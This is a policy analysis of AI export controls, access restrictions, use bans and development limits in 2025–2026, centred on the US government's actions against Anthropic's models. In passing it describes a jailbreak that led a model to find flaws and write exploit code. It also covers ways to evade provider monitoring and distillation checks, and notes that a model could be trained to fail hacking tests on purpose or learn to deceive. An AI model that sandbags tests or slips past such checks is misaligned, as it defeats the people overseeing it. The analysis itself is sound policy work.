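BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, best known for its caps on chips, created the first American export control on model weights. It covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", according to its summary in the Federal Register. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and customers use the model over the internet. The new category, 4E091, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and companies would have needed a licence to send their weights to most countries. The rule also covered some weights made abroad and added a red flag for cloud providers asked to help companies from certain countries train such a model.

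Open-weight models were exempt. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that export law generally does not apply to published material. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one partner in India, but not to publish them. The exemption has a practical basis, since BIS can't keep a file that anyone can download from reaching a particular country. However, it puts the least restriction on publishing weights, which is harder to reverse than any other kind of release.

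No company ever had to comply, because BIS dropped enforcement of the whole rule in May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text remained in the regulations, which left companies to judge the risk, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS formally removed on 19 November 2026.

Removing the control probably made little difference to security. Leading developers already have strong commercial reasons to keep their weights secret, and a licence requirement does not stop theft. The control also did not cover customers who only send requests to a model, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. Nearly everyone uses closed models this way, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to restrict that access.

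### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June President Trump responded to such models with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order calls for a classified test of hacking ability and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

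On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Three days later, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export (a "deemed export"), even inside the country. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic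 had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not mention.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

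After two weeks of almost daily talks, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for named organisations on 26 June. This covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June a further letter said a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

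*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security weaknesses, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic's own, more specific list of commitments promises officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary industry standard. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

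OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but was limiting it at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to reporting cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

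### A letter to one company

The June directive was an "is informed" letter, the same instrument BIS had used to stop Nvidia selling the H20 chip to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the directive. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's letter cited that risk. It did not describe the jailbreak, and Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of one.

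Both grounds are open to challenge. The BIS opinions that had kept rented computing power outside export law also covered remote access to software, and BIS still had them on its website. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

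No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose staff in Canada had lost access, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. BIS seems to have been more careful since then. Its November rule on rented computing power controls the chips inside a data centre, so BIS does not have to argue that remote access is an export.

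Mayer Brown suggests an alternative to letters that would keep much of their speed. BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish them under 0Y521, a holding category for technologies it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Every developer would then know what was controlled. BIS has deleted its only published definition of a controlled model but can still impose controls by letter.

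### Licensing in practice

The government's argument rests on urgency and on Anthropic's conduct. An ordinary rule takes months, and an attacker with a powerful hacking tool could do serious damage in that time. A senior official told FOX Business that the company had been reckless in responding to problems with Fable 5 and unwilling to address officials' concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Mayer Brown is sceptical of the legal theory but thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign military use a factual basis.

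The dispute is mostly about procedure and evidence, because few critics deny that a government might need to act quickly. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, acknowledges that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

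The critics are persuasive on procedure. The libertarian Cato Institute dislikes the way the FDA approves medicines, but argues that an informal system is worse in some respects, because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds under a process Congress can oversee. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no formal appeal, so it negotiated in private. The DEA's immediate suspension orders also take effect at once, but the registrant then gets a hearing and can ask a court to review the outcome.

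The public evidence for the control is also thin. If weaker models can produce the same exploit, removing Fable 5 denied attackers very little, while many security teams lost models they were using. Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models itself and had a strong interest in the result, but the government has published no evaluation that contradicts it. Anthropic also says that testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

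Whether this amounts to licensing depends on how literally one reads the June order. The Center for American Progress argues that the directive issued ten days later starkly contradicts the order's promise of no mandatory licensing. Strictly, the promise only limits what that section of the order authorises, and Lutnick relied on a different law. But a company deciding whether to volunteer a model for review now knows what might happen if officials object, and OpenAI's delayed launch suggests that officials can hold back a release just by asking. Anthropic's experience also makes the review less attractive, because by its account it had cooperated with testing and still lost access to its market within days. The government had a long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and without published reasons, outsiders cannot rule out that the dispute affected the decision.

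The voluntary framework has not cleared this up. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Large developers agreed to it at a meeting the next day, according to Nolan (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview, and a coalition from the left and right has asked for the framework to be published, according to Stan (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

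A hacking test should probably stay classified, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to fail them on purpose. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure, the deadlines or how a company can contest a decision. A small developer can't prepare for a review if only its larger competitors have read the rules.

### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, sold under different conditions. Anthropic kept this arrangement for their successors. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The EPA similarly lets only certified applicators use riskier pesticides.

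For the vetted version, most of the checking happens before access. Someone has to confirm that the applicant is a real organisation, does the kind of work it describes, and can control which employees use the account. Its profession then serves as evidence of its purpose, as a doctor's licence does in medicine. In June the government took part in the vetting directly when Lutnick's second letter listed the approved organisations, which Anthropic described as operating and defending critical infrastructure. HSF Kramer adds that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality. That would help it obey a similar order without shutting everyone out, but nationality is a poor guide to intentions, since a rule based on it would exclude a Canadian legal assistant and admit an American criminal.

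For the public version, classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check every request and the model's output, and block anything that looks like a dangerous task. Fable users can't simply ignore a classifier the way a farmer can ignore a pesticide label. Classifiers can therefore restrict individual uses of a general-purpose product without a list of all the permitted ones, which no older programme could do.

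Attackers and defenders make similar requests, so they are hard to tell apart. A request to find the flaws in a piece of code might come from its author or from a thief. Anthropic therefore sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Suppose users send 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would block 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

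Since the June changes, Anthropic sends a blocked Fable 5 request to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. A programmer whose request is blocked by mistake gets a worse answer instead of a refusal, so each false alarm does much less harm. Few of the older controls have a similar fallback.

The safety margin also means that some jailbreaks matter much more than others. A jailbreak that unlocks a single routine task may only allow requests that the filter was blocking out of caution. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a range of harmful behaviour, is far worse. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June, but Anthropic expects someone eventually will. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have proposed rating each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily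 others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first measure. With a published scale of this kind, both sides could have argued in June about how serious the finding was, and not just about each other's good faith.

### What the provider can monitor

A company that runs its own model can see each request, the answer and the account involved, and can close that account the same day. A cloud provider that only rents out the chips sees far less. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse across many conversations, because an attacker may split a plan into steps that each look innocent. It acknowledges that this has been costly, since some customers don't want their data stored.

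The monitoring still has gaps. Thirty days of records may be too few to reconstruct a slow operation. An attacker can also use one company's model for half of a task and a competitor's for the rest. Anthropic has promised to share what it learns about misuse with the government. The June order also sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but it is meant for finding and fixing flaws rather than identifying suspicious customers.

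Requests from vetted organisations pass through fewer filters, so an attacker can gain more from a stolen password or a dishonest employee at one of them than from an ordinary account. It would make sense to monitor these users closely, but they include companies with secrets of their own, which may object to an AI company keeping records of every weakness in their networks.

These restrictions work only as long as no one copies the model's weights. If someone does, the provider can no longer see how the copy is used. As with a laboratory's pathogens, an inventory would not reveal the copying, because nothing would be missing.

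### Training a rival on the answers

A competitor can also acquire much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model can gain skills that would have taken much longer to develop independently, though it will not be an exact copy.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models to build competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials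 defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks.

Providers have great trouble enforcing terms of service that forbid distillation. Classifiers for hacking or biology do not help, because most of the questions a distiller needs are ordinary ones about mathematics, programming or law. Volume is a better clue, but a distiller can divide its questions among many accounts. A million questions sent from 1,000 accounts over 30 days come to about 33 per account per day, fewer than many paying customers send. The provider has to notice that the accounts are connected, perhaps through shared payment details, network addresses or patterns in the questions. Resellers make this harder, since thousands of real customers may share one account.

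A provider can make each answer less useful by withholding the model's detailed reasoning and giving only the result, but this also makes it harder for honest users to check for mistakes. Volume limits and identity checks place a similar burden on legitimate customers. The June directive showed that Anthropic could verify little about its users at short notice.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts may be biased, since the American government is seeking to justify restrictions and people close to the developers may want to protect the companies' reputations. The disagreement matters because delaying the public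 release of an American model also delays Chinese developers if they rely heavily on distillation. If they rely mostly on their own research, the delay holds back American customers and leaves Chinese developers' progress almost unchanged.

### Open weights and how long a restriction lasts

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on private machines, where no provider keeps records, applies classifiers or closes accounts. Users can also retrain the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The developer can publish a safer version later, but can't recall the copies people already have. American export law doesn't generally apply to published weights, and the voluntary framework is also of little use because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

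A restriction on a closed model therefore works only until someone releases an open model that is about as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, which prompted the June directive. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated it at six to seven months.

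If Epoch AI's figure held for Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, an open model with similar hacking skills would arrive between early December and early January. The estimate is rough because benchmarks don't capture everything that matters in a real attack. The gap could also widen if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights. Even after an open release, the expensive hardware needed to run a large model would deter some attackers. But a government that restricts a closed model should plan for a similar open model to appear within months rather than years.

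On this view, restricting access is meant to give defenders time to fix their software first. If vetted organisations get a model a month before the public, and an open equivalent follows the public release by six months, defenders have seven months to find and repair the flaws such a model can exploit. The June order's trusted partners and vulnerability clearinghouse both serve that purpose. The June directive worked against it by taking Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it for defence for two weeks, a noticeable share of a six-month lead.

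The only restriction left to developers of open models is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), removing material on cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, still above its predecessor's 33 percent. Most of the remaining hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also train the model on the missing material.

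## Rules on what AI may be built for and used for

Customer checks and filters limit who gets full use of a model. Other rules prohibit certain uses for everyone, including trustworthy customers. Legislatures have banned a handful of AI uses this way, and AI companies ban many more in their contracts. In 2026 the Pentagon declared one of those companies a security risk after it refused to delete two such clauses.

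### The European list

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act originally banned eight practices. A company may not, for example, scrape facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database, and the police may not use AI to predict from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the fines six months later. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes, and research on systems that have not reached the market.

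One of the eight bans covers AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, such as software that listens to a call centre's staff and flags anyone who sounds angry.

| Words in the ban | What an inspector has to establish | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| "workplace and education institutions" | Where the software is running | Little |
| "infer emotions" | Whether it labels a feeling, such as anger, or a physical state, such as tiredness | Some |
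| "medical or safety reasons" (an exception) | Why the employer installed it | A lot |

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data such as a face or voice, so it does not cover software that looks for anger in employees' emails. They also let a call centre analyse its customers' voices for anger, although using the same program on the employee's voice in the same call can be illegal. The safety exception does not cover general monitoring of stress. A company could still falsely claim a safety purpose, but there will usually be evidence against the claim in the sales contract and in what managers did with the results.

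In July 2026 the EU added two more bans, which have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the bill through Parliament, called the result an outright ban on "nudification" apps. That description is fair for an app built only to undress people in photographs. But under the wording quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, it also matters whether the provider has taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures", and that test will probably decide whether a general image generator is banned.

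Providers know when the law starts to apply, but they have to guess whether their filters are good enough. The law's recitals help a little by naming kinds of safeguard, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking prompts and outputs. A standard is probably better than an absolute rule, because no filter is perfect and an absolute rule would make any general image generator illegal the first time a user got past its safeguards.

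The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). The Commission had wanted those duties to begin once technical standards were ready. Parliament and the member states insisted on a fixed date, Cuatrecasas reports. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late, legislators will have to choose between enforcing duties that nobody knows how to meet and postponing them again. The digital-rights network EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies may still export AI systems that the EU bans at home.

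The most visible enforcement so far has been under other laws. The Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexual images, including those made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. The new bans did not yet apply, so the investigators relied on older rules for data protection and online platforms. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

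### American bans on named uses

The United States has no equivalent of Article 5. Congress has dealt with one harmful use, in the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. States have written most of the other bans.

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Only a licensed professional may offer therapy there. The professional may use AI for scheduling and notes, but not to talk to a client as a therapist would or to make treatment decisions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Because licences can be checked, a company that sells an "AI therapist" to people in Illinois is easy to catch. A general chatbot that discusses a user's depression is probably legal as long as its maker doesn't offer it as therapy. The ban therefore mainly restricts what companies claim, much as the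 rules on off-label medicines do, and people may still use an ordinary chatbot for the same purpose.

Texas's test is much harder to apply because it depends on intent. Since January 2026, the state has forbidden anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. A developer who carelessly builds a chatbot that encourages suicide doesn't break this rule, and proving intent usually requires internal emails. The state attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

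In October 2024, the Biden administration published a list of AI uses forbidden to national-security agencies. It barred them, for example, from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. Some entries covered only uses that were already unlawful. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind this policy and told agencies to review everything done under it, but he did not publicly withdraw the list at the time. It is unclear how far agencies still follow the list, and outsiders could hardly tell, because most of the work it covers is secret.

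### Usage policies

AI companies forbid far more uses of AI than any legislature does. A customer accepts the developer's usage policy when opening an account, and the developer can close the account if the customer breaks the policy. Developers look for violations using the same classifiers and account records they use to control access.

The enforcement figures that AI companies publish are hard to interpret. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of policy violators since February 2024. In the first half of 2025 it sent about 75,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, compared with 947 in the same months of 2024. OpenAI had more users by then and better means of detection, so the increase doesn't measure how much abuse grew. The figures also leave out violations the company missed. Reviewing a random sample of conversations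 would help estimate that number but would intrude on customers' privacy.

A usage policy is weakest when the developer can't see how its model is being used. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models banned military uses, but researchers linked to the Chinese army adapted one for military intelligence, and Meta could do little except object. A company can also change its own policy, as OpenAI did in January 2024 when it dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses.

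### Two clauses in a Pentagon contract

In every earlier case, a government wanted to restrict a product and the seller at best complied. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the seller wanted the restrictions and the government opposed them. Judge Rita Lin recounts the dispute in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

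Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for this work was looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations, but it still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

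On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.) He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

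Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official whose four-page memorandum gave the reasons for the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

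Neither clause set a clear limit. There is no agreed number of people at which surveillance becomes "mass", and people can be involved in a weapon's decisions to any degree. Anthropic also had no way to notice a violation, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that a safeguard in the government version of Claude gave them. The clauses therefore depended on the Pentagon's willingness to keep its word, so it is a little surprising that the fight over them was so intense.

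The Pentagon was worried about control. Michael said Anthropic had told officials they could call in real time to ask for an exception, and that no commander would want to depend on a supplier answering the phone. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing press reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

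### Two courts, two designations

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin issued an injunction that suspended the measures before her but still let the Pentagon stop using Claude and hire another supplier. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the designation made under the other law (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). The court was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

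The final rulings also went in opposite directions. Section 3252, the law at issue in Lin's case, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. By August the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military computers, and argued only that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence that it would. She held that the Pentagon had skipped required steps and that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public.

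The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority read the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good motives. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. On free speech, the majority concluded that Hegseth had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term and not for its opinions.

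| Measure | What it did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's directive | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Forbade them any business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down in August |
| Designation under section 3252 | Kept Anthropic out of national-security systems | Lin struck it down in August |
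| Designation under the 2018 Act | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain | In force |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

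The majority's best practical argument is that many contractors build Claude into their own products, and the Pentagon would have needed a long time to examine each use. But Anthropic objected to only two kinds of work, so an order keeping Claude out of those would have dealt with much of the problem. The majority also reads the law very broadly. Every developer shapes its model in training, so Anthropic differed from the others in refusing to accept a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, an American developer that wants to restrict military uses of its model can lose much more than the contract. Anthropic told the court in California that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

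### Constitutional limits on American rules

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The government has more freedom when it buys than when it regulates, and Lin decided that a ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors went far beyond buying. A government can therefore do much to restrict AI uses through conditions in its own contracts, as long as it doesn't use them to punish critics.

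Rules for everybody else are more open to First Amendment challenges, because much of what AI produces is text and images. California banned certain deceptive deepfakes about elections in 2024. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down the following year, because it also covered satire and other protected speech. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's own words count as speech. In May 2025, a Florida judge hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to rule at that early stage that they do. Bans that target a specific injury, such as publishing intimate images of somebody without consent, are probably more likely to survive a challenge than bans on misleading people.

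Duties to disclose can also raise free-speech problems. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. A duty to report safety tests should be easier to defend, because developers would be reporting facts instead of opinions on a controversial subject. But a developer could argue that describing a "catastrophic risk" is itself an opinion.

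Administrative law limits agencies even where speech isn't involved. An agency needs authority from Congress, and since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The agency must also follow the required procedure and give its real reasons. The EPA lost its second dicamba approval because it hadn't followed the procedure. Lin faulted the Pentagon on all these grounds, and noted that its explanation had changed during the lawsuit. An agency that stretches an old law to cover AI, as the Commerce Department did with its June directive on Anthropic's models, invites a legal challenge. A legislature can avoid most of these problems by naming the forbidden use in the statute.

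In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the department has to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution overrides that law.

### Forbidding development

Some campaigners want to stop developers from building certain systems. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves, but it left the final list to negotiators. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree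 that it can be done safely.

A prohibition on development is only as good as the chance of noticing a breach, and that varies widely.

| Proposed limit | Evidence of a breach | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set number of operations | Chips, electricity use and training logs | Usually, if the chips are registered |
| No AI that can copy itself to other computers without permission | Tests of the model | Only with access to the model |
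| No AI control over launching nuclear weapons | The design of a military command system | Hardly |
| No superintelligence | No agreed test | No |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025 built around the first of these. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. The two limits support each other. At 40 percent of top speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster would need

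10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

or about five years, to reach the forbidden total. A cheat could link 100 small clusters and finish in under three weeks if the connections cost nothing. In practice they would slow the work considerably, and 1,600 chips are harder to hide than 16.

This rule is clear but very strict. Even DeepSeek-V3, which is already far behind the best models, took more than 10^24 operations to train. Better algorithms would let developers achieve more and more below the limit, so the draft also restricts research on them. The research restriction is much harder to check, because a researcher can think of a better algorithm without buying any chips.

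Limits on capabilities target the danger more directly, but someone has to test for those capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour regulating companies instead of models, point out that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also warn that developers have a reason not to look for such properties if finding one brings legal duties. A treaty could weaken that incentive by giving inspectors access to unfinished models, though few companies or governments would welcome inspectors.

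Arms control has precedents for restricting both activities that are hard to detect and activities that are easier to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it. Nuclear tests shake the ground, so seismologists can detect most of them from other countries. A large AI training run is somewhere in between. It needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity, but from outside the building looks much like an ordinary data centre.

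### Uses, models or companies

Supporters of use-based rules point out that the same model can write poems, screen job applicants and help plan a burglary. They argue that regulating the harmful uses leaves developers free to experiment and lets agencies that already understand banking or medicine apply that knowledge. They also argue that it makes the person who decides how to use the model responsible for that use.

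Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some of the worst risks don't begin with the user. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, a company that installs it can't be expected to notice, and may itself be deceived. They add that legislators can't foresee the uses of a general-purpose technology. Their main example of the burden of regulating use is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A shop that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

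The example is a good argument against broad paperwork duties but a weaker one against banning a few specific uses. Texas replaced the bill with the narrower law based on intent. Illinois's therapy ban requires no assessment from anyone who isn't offering therapy. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some use rules are worthwhile, and they disagree with the other side mostly about which risks such rules can handle.

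Rules for models, by contrast, have the advantage of applying before anyone uses a system. They usually rely on the amount of computing power used in training, which has become a poor guide to capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that this amount is hard to define. A developer may restart a failed run from an earlier copy, or use one model to generate training data for another, and the law must specify whether that computing counts. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, its training may never end. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one and exempt in another.

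That is why Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test based on a company's spending, for example $1 billion a year on research into advanced general-purpose AI. A covered company might have to report regularly on new capabilities and safety tests, whether or not it had released anything, so nobody would need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The rule could also cover dangers that no single model creates, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the safety team's tools.

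They compare this with finance, where a bank's conduct can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast it with medicines, which seldom change after leaving the factory. The comparison with finance fits a company that constantly updates its models and runs them on its own servers. It fits open-weight models less well, because after release they are more like medicines.

A company might split its research among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham split would be obvious. Tracing owners can be slow when there are thousands of them, as BIS's rule on companies owned by listed firms shows, but it should be manageable with five to ten American developers.

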